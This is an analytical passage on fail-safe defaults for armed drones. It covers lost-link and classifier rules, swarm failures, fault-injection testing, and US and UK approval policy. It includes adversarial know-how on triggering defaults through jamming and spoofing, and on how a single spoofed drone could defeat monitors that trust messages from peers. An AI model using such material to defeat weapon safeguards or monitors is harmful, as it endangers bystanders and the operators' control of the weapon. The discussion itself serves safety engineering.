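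Whether "unknown" is a cautious default for a classifier depends on the orders in force. Under weapons free, which lets a crew fire at unidentified aircraft, that default could put a friendly jet in danger. Whoever sets the classifier's default therefore needs to know how the engagement function and the crew will use its output.

The Department of Defense treats a classifier fault more strictly than a lost link. After losing its link, a weapon may still engage a target that a person chose earlier, until the authorisation expires. After a detected fault in target classification, it should alert the operator and not select or engage any target autonomously, even one from a preconfigured group. The stricter rule makes sense because the earlier choice is useful only if the weapon can still recognise what the person chose. However, the rule applies only to detected faults, and the classifier that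 reported the harvester as a tank had not detected one.

A navigation fault should usually stop engagement too, since a drone that has lost its position can't confirm that it is still inside the approved area. A recognition fault needn't affect navigation unless the drone navigates by camera. For a gun that is a ship's last defence, ending all engagement may be too dangerous. Its designers could have it switch to a simpler fire-control mode without learned components, which would make the gun less capable but still able to fire.

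### Learning during a mission

Tests of a learned component show how one version behaves, so they no longer apply if the component keeps learning. In precept DSP-13, the Department of Defense says newly learned behaviour should not affect a system's safety functions until somebody has validated it. A drone can record what it learns and store new decision rules for later analysis, but it should keep flying on the old ones. Under OSP-11, the operator should also be able to switch learning off.

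The guide is less strict elsewhere. It describes missions in which operators leave learning on and the machine acts on new rules. The decision to allow this involves weighing the value of the new behaviour against the risks of "using non-validated decision logic". Those include safety risks, which is hard to reconcile with DSP-13. The safest reading is that a drone may adapt during a mission only where a mistake can't affect safety, for example in how it compresses its video. Engagement, the monitor and the recovery function should never qualify, because engineers can't verify something that changes after they have tested it.

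Switching learning off also keeps the fleet consistent. If 20 identical drones each learn from different missions, they become slightly different, and testing one provides weaker evidence about the others. But switching learning off doesn't make any of them safe in unfamiliar conditions, and a network that never changes will keep making the same mistake.

Programmes will want to retrain their networks often between missions. Run-time assurance is appealing partly because it might let them do so without repeating the whole safety case, since the safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promise "separation" and argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. Some retesting is needed even with a sound monitor, because a retrained network may fly closer to the limits and trip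 the monitor five times as often, which could matter a great deal if each trip ends a mission.

### When a whole swarm trips

Suppose 50 drones fly together, and each has a monitor that trips falsely in 1% of hours. If the trips are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one drone drops out in a given hour, and the rest can carry on. But identical drones run the same software and fly through the same fog and jamming, so one unfamiliar pattern on the ground could trip all 50 monitors within seconds.

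A default that is safe for one drone may not be safe for 50. If they all return to a landing site that can take one drone every two minutes, landing them all takes about 100 minutes. If each arrives with an hour's fuel, about 20 will run out before they can land. Planners can spread the drones over several sites and heights, and have some circle while others land. For a swarm protecting troops, they also need to decide how many drones may leave before the defence collapses, and what replaces it.

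DSP-10 calls for designers to minimise common-cause failures that lead to high or serious risks. Its example is a swarm in which each drone has unique and redundant navigation controls. The Department of Defense also wants the response to cover the loss of several systems at once. Experience with digital controls in nuclear plants supports this concern. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that the main common-cause worry there is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

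If half the swarm used a different classifier, a fault in one design might stop 25 drones instead of 50. The programme would have to test and maintain two classifiers, and the benefit would shrink if engineers trained both on the same pictures. It may be cheaper to keep one classifier and vary the monitors, so that some drones check position and others check elapsed time.

The drones could also share reports by radio and treat many trips at once as a sign of jamming or deception. But Al-Eryani finds that a monitor relying only on messages from other machines, and on models of those machines, can't tolerate even one corrupted channel. A single captured or spoofed drone might then cause the rest to return home. Each drone therefore needs some evidence of its own before it follows the group, and a swarm defending people should not withdraw just because most of its members report a fault.

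## Writing and testing the requirement

Suppose the contract for an armed drone includes the requirement "The system shall fail safe". Testers cut the radio link, and the drone lands in an empty field with two live weapons aboard. The contractor argues that the drone met the requirement because it hurt nobody, but the buyer disagrees because somebody now has to walk up to two live weapons. They can't settle this from the contract, because it doesn't specify what counts as a failure, how quickly the drone must react, where it should go or what should happen to its weapons.

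The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) recommends that every requirement come with a way to demonstrate it, including meaningful measures of acceptable performance in tests and operations. A requirement to "fail safe" does not meet this recommendation on its own, because it includes nothing testers can measure.

### The parts of a usable requirement

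A usable requirement covers one trigger in one phase of the mission. This example is for a drone that loses its link over contested ground.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Valid commands have arrived for less than half of the last 20 seconds |
| Detection time | The drone responds within 2 seconds of the trigger |
| Phase of mission | From crossing the front line until the order to go home, unless the drone is committed to a target |
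| Vehicle action | Fly the stored route to the first recovery point |
| Weapon status | Locked |
| Who may override | The operator, with a coded command, after seeing a fresh report from the drone |
| When it expires | When the operator takes over, or on landing |
| Next default | If fuel is too low, fly to the second recovery point; if the drone loses its position, follow the rule for lost navigation |

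The trigger measures the share of time the link is down because links often fail intermittently. A ten-second timer that restarts with every command would never run out if the link came back for one second in every nine, even though the operator could do almost nothing with such a link.

The override needs a named person because two control stations may reach the drone at the same time. The US Department of Defense recommends that one operator keep positive and active control while handing a vehicle over to another. If a second station connects to a lost drone, as happened with the Fire Scout near Washington, the requirement has to specify whose commands the drone follows.

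The chain of next defaults has to end, so each default should depend on fewer working parts than the one before. If the second relies on the same satellite receiver as the first, losing that receiver makes both unusable. Returning to base takes an engine, plenty of fuel and a known position. Flying to a nearer recovery point takes less fuel. Coming down at once with the weapons locked takes little more than working controls, so it belongs last, even though it may be the worst choice for anyone below.

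### Twenty cases for one drone

The next table uses a hypothetical reusable drone that carries a camera and two small guided weapons. A neural network suggests targets, but the drone fires only on its operator's order. "Committed" means the time between that order and the weapon's release. In every case the drone also alerts the operator if it can.

| Phase | Lost link | Lost navigation | Classifier outside tested conditions | Weapon fault |
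|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Lock weapons and stay put | Don't take off | Take off only with the classifier switched off | Don't take off; keep people away |
| Over friendly forces | Lock weapons; circle in reserved airspace, then return by the announced route | Lock weapons; operator steers by camera | Stop suggesting targets; keep watching | Lock weapons; go to a remote strip by a route that avoids troops |
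| Over contested ground | Lock weapons; return to the first recovery point | Lock weapons; operator steers by camera, or the drone comes down early in a planned empty area | Stop suggesting targets; operator identifies them by eye | Lock weapons; return to a remote strip |
| Committed to a target | Fire only if the order is under 20 seconds old and the drone still sees the target; otherwise cancel and climb away | Cancel unless the operator confirms the target on video | Cancel; operator may give a new order after identifying the target by eye | Cancel; turn away from people and treat the weapon as live |
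| Recovery with an unspent weapon | Go to a remote strip by the announced route | Operator steers to the strip, or the drone comes down in a planned empty area | Keep the classifier off and continue | Go to a remote strip; nobody approaches until a specialist has checked the weapon |

The hardest choice is what the drone should do if the link fails after the order to fire. Troops may be depending on the shot, and an order a few seconds old is usually still what the operator wants. But on the busier road from the earlier example, where somebody arrives every 50 seconds on average, the chance that a bystander arrives within 20 seconds is 33%, compared with 2% on the quieter road. Twenty seconds therefore works as an upper limit for acting on the order, and a commander should shorten it near a town. If the weapon needs the operator's guidance after release, the drone should cancel the shot at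 once, because nobody could steer the weapon.

Losing navigation over contested ground is nearly as difficult. An operator with a clear video feed can steer by roads and rivers, but not through cloud or without a link. A crosswind of 30 km/h then pushes the drone half a kilometre off course every minute. If the planned empty area is 5 km from the nearest village, the drone could be over the village in about ten minutes. Coming down early may waste a drone that would have recovered its satellite signals a minute later, but waiting endangers people who have no part in the mission.

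Lost navigation also makes it unclear which row applies, because the drone works out its phase partly from its position. A drone that drifts back across the front line may keep following the rules for contested ground. The requirement can specify that the drone applies the strictest weapon status of any phase it might be in. This adds little restriction, since the drone is already barred from firing without a known position unless the operator confirms the target.

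A drone returning with a faulty weapon may have to land at either a main base, which has fire crews and specialists, or a remote strip, which has neither but where an explosion would endanger far fewer people. The strip is better if the drone can reach it and it is out of the enemy's reach.

The classifier column depends on a trigger that may not work. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) examine an imaginary air-traffic assistant in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They point out that it can be hard to detect when such a system reaches the edge of its design domain, the conditions it was designed for. They suggest designing for a margin beyond the expected conditions, but call validating these domains an open research question. Engineers can at least base the trigger on conditions that the drone can measure. If they tested the classifier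 only in daylight below 2,000 metres, darkness or a greater height should trigger the default, but an unfamiliar vehicle in good light still won't.

### What the commander sets

Engineers should permanently set anything that is right on every mission or too dangerous to get wrong. On this drone, no commander should be able to unlock a faulty weapon, let the classifier fire by itself or keep a fire order valid for more than 20 seconds. The commander can choose the recovery points, the line where contested ground begins and how long the drone circles, and can shorten the 20-second limit.

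Suppose one fixed set of defaults would be unsuitable for 10% of missions. Letting commanders choose the defaults reduces this to 2%, but staff enter the wrong settings on another 3% of missions. About 5% of missions then have unsuitable defaults, half as many as before. However, a wrong entry can do more harm than an unsuitable fixed default, for example by sending the drone to a strip the enemy captured last week. If wrong entries do three times as much harm on average, the fixed defaults do slightly less harm overall.

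A few ready-made packages of settings reduce these mistakes. Three options in each of the 20 cells would give about 3.5 billion combinations, too many for any programme to test, whereas four packages have 80 cells in total. The drone can also display its loaded settings for a second person to check, reject a recovery point beyond its range, and discard every setting after landing so that none carries over to the next flight. The US Department of Defense recommends that whoever controls an uncrewed system verify that it is in the intended state before each task. A crew taking over during a mission should therefore check the lost-link settings as well as the fuel.

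### When an enemy wants the default

An enemy can cause three of the four triggers from a distance, by jamming the link, jamming or falsifying navigation signals, or presenting the classifier with something unfamiliar. A 2018 briefing to the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, listed enemy jamming or takeover as a safety concern for uncrewed systems. The corresponding list in the 2021 guide includes "loss of necessary and intended communications" but doesn't mention jamming. A programme that works only from the newer list might plan for accidental failures and overlook deliberate ones.

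Engineers should therefore ask what an enemy would gain by triggering each cell. If strange camouflage trips the classifier's monitor and cancels a shot, the operator can identify the vehicle by eye and give a new order, so the enemy gains only a few seconds. If jamming sends the drone home, the enemy gets rid of it for hours. Designers could make jamming less rewarding by having the drone leave the jammed area, retry the link and go home only if that fails. But the drone would then burn more fuel and spend longer near the enemy.

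Keeping a default secret doesn't help for long, because an enemy can jam a dozen drones and watch where they go. Varying the recovery point helps more. Suppose a drone has three recovery points, where accidents destroy 1%, 1% and 4% of arriving drones. Choosing among them at random raises the average accident rate from 1% to 2%, but an enemy waiting at one of them meets the drone only a third of the time. Random choice is worthwhile if the enemy would otherwise be waiting at the usual point on more than about 1.5% of flights.

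Using three routes instead of one creates more work, because friendly batteries need to know about all three and testers have to fly them. The state of the weapons shouldn't vary, because troops and recovery crews need to know for certain whether a drone that has lost its link can fire, even if the enemy knows too.

### Testing the transitions

Most of the danger arises when a weapon moves from one state to another, so engineers draw a state transition matrix, a grid showing which state may follow which. A drone with eight states has 56 possible transitions. If the design allows 15, testers need to confirm that those 15 work and try hard to provoke the other 41, such as a jump from "weapons locked" to "firing". The US Department of Defense recommends designs that prevent hazardous transitions and let operators verify each change.

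Testers trigger defaults by deliberately causing faults at chosen moments, which is called fault injection. They might freeze the video while commands still get through, shift the reported position, or make a weapon falsely report that it has left. Timing matters as much as the type of fault. Cutting the link two seconds before the drone crosses the front line tests whether the drone applies the right row, and restoring the link halfway through the response tests whether the drone can leave a default safely.

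Faults also occur together. Four triggers can combine in 15 ways, so five phases have 75 cases, even ignoring the order in which the faults occur. In some combinations, two cells conflict. If the link and navigation fail just after an order to fire, one cell permits the shot and the other forbids it unless the operator confirms the target, which is impossible without the link. The requirement needs a rule for such conflicts. "The stricter weapon status wins" is sensible for this drone, but it could be fatal for a ship relying on a gun as its last defence. Jamming may well disable the link and navigation together, so testers should try that pair first.

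Trials under real jamming produce effects that injected faults tend to miss, such as links fading in and out, several radios degrading at once, and operators getting confused. Ranges usually have to restrict jamming to protect civilian radio users, so it may be milder in trials than in war. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires programmes to analyse and mitigate the differences between a test environment and the final operational system.

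Testers should measure the time to reach the default from the moment the fault begins, so that the result includes any delay in detecting it. They should also count missed faults and wrong entries, including false trips and responses to the wrong fault, and measure how long the operator takes to understand what the drone is doing. Larwood and colleagues treat output that a person can't understand in time as a failure in itself, and such output can lead people to ignore the machine or follow it blindly.

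### What forty trials can establish

If every one of $n$ independent trials succeeds, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Forty perfect trials are therefore compatible with a default that fails one time in 14. With a single failure in the 40, the limit rises to about 11%. If the programme spreads the trials evenly over the 20 cells, each cell gets two, too few to learn almost anything about that cell alone. Testers can combine results from cells that share a mechanism. For example, if the same software detects a lost link in every phase, all the lost-link trials are evidence about detection, though not about whether the drone then goes to the right place.

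Forty trials will almost certainly expose a fault that occurs one time in five, but they have only a 33% chance of exposing one that occurs one time in a hundred. Testers can also use the trials to estimate response times. If the slowest of the 40 responses took six seconds, they can be 95% confident that at least 93% of responses under the same conditions will take no longer.

The chance that a weapon wrongly enters a safe state depends on how long it flies. If it completes 40 flights of three hours each without a wrong entry, the true rate could still be one every 40 hours. At that rate, about 22% of ten-hour missions would include at least one.

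Simulation can run all 75 cases thousands of times, but every run repeats any mistake in the model of the drone or the enemy. The US Department of Defense requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit the models and simulators that support its buying decisions. Simulation is useful for finding the worst combinations and timings, which the programme can then test in flight.

### Who accepts the risk

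Under MIL-STD-882E, a designated official accepts the remaining risk before the drone exposes people to it. If commanders can change the defaults, that official needs to accept the risk of the most dangerous package of defaults a commander may choose, since the typical one may be much safer. The commander is responsible for choosing a suitable package on the day. If any cell let the drone pick its own target, the programme might also need the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

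In 2026 the Pentagon made it harder to delay approvals for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these systems. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. If officials don't answer a request within 30 days, it goes to Hegseth's office.

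A military service may no longer repeat a weapon's safety review for the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change has introduced a new danger, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The release adds that the memorandum it describes does not change the rules for operating counter-drone systems or authorise compromises to public safety.

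A Pentagon-led group called Joint Interagency Task Force 401 coordinates the safety reviews. It will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safeguards (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). The task force must synchronise the reviews with a new official, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth created that post by memo (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the official oversees drone and counter-drone investments and operations across the department.

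The division of work was still changing in November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a version of the guidance dated 5 November dropped the role of a deputy general counsel for the portfolio manager's programmes. Legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser.

### The case for faster review, and against

Under the corrected memorandum, officials must record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", including when a base waits months for a working defence. This partly fixes a gap in MIL-STD-882E, under which the deaths of troops killed because a weapon held fire may not appear in any hazard log.

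Repeat reviews can also cause more deaths than they prevent. Suppose a second review takes 60 days, and each day there is a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack in which the weapon would save ten lives. The delay then causes 0.06 expected deaths. If the review has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill two people, it prevents 0.04 expected deaths, so skipping it is better. If the weapon is going somewhere new and the chance of finding such a fault is 10%, the review prevents 0.2 expected deaths, well above the 0.06 caused by the delay.

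The argument therefore depends on what counts as the same use case. A gun that moves from a desert base to a base beside an airport has the same hardware, but hitting the wrong aircraft could now kill hundreds. A new default action for when the weapon loses its link changes what the weapon does as much as a new part might. Programmes should treat both the move and the new default as material changes.

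The US Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would provide a clearer test, though it is not law. It would require testers to identify every new operating state of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's testing director could order extra tests of each new state, and a new trial of the whole system if the state transition matrix had changed. Approvals would last three years and would also cover "substantially similar" variants, which could reopen the same argument. The bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. Because drones are equipment, this exemption would probably cover many counter-drone guns.

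*Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that in February 2026 border officers used a military laser at Fort Bliss to shoot at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Another inspection of the laser might not have prevented this, because the failures were in identification and coordination. The incident is therefore a better argument for defining the use case broadly than for repeating every review. Federal agencies have since signed an agreement on countering drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

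A more serious objection is that the memorandum makes refusing harder than approving. An official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force, which exists to speed things up. Someone with vague but justified doubts may find it easier to approve. The interim approvals also rest on tests that may be too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 7% one. These approvals would be much safer if each had an expiry date and required units to report every wrong entry. After a thousand hours in service without a wrong entry, the highest plausible rate would fall to about one in 330 hours.

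### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 covers all military AI, and the ministry calls it its principal policy framework for adopting the technology safely and responsibly. Programmes must demonstrate that an AI system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its design domain. Where an enemy could plausibly push the system outside that domain, programmes must carefully consider how it should fail, and the directive gives both "fail safe" and "fail operational" as options. Having this choice suits weapons better than a requirement that they always fail safe.

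In Britain, the level of ethical risk determines who must approve it. One of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, ministers must approve a Critical risk, while the organisation running the project can usually approve a Minor one. When an AI system moves from development into service, the responsible officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk of using it. The American memorandum instead requires officials to use another service's existing documents to speed up approval. The British rule is slower, but it gives someone who knows the new surroundings a reason to check how they differ from the old ones.

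The ministry's directive may be harder to follow than it looks. The ministry describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The directive requires programmes to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate", which leaves them to decide what rate is appropriate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service as its surroundings change or adversaries adapt.

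The directive also requires that if an AI system behaves outside acceptable bounds, users take it out of use until somebody has reviewed it. That works for an office planning tool, but if the system is a ship's only air defence, the programme needs to decide beforehand what will defend the ship during the review.
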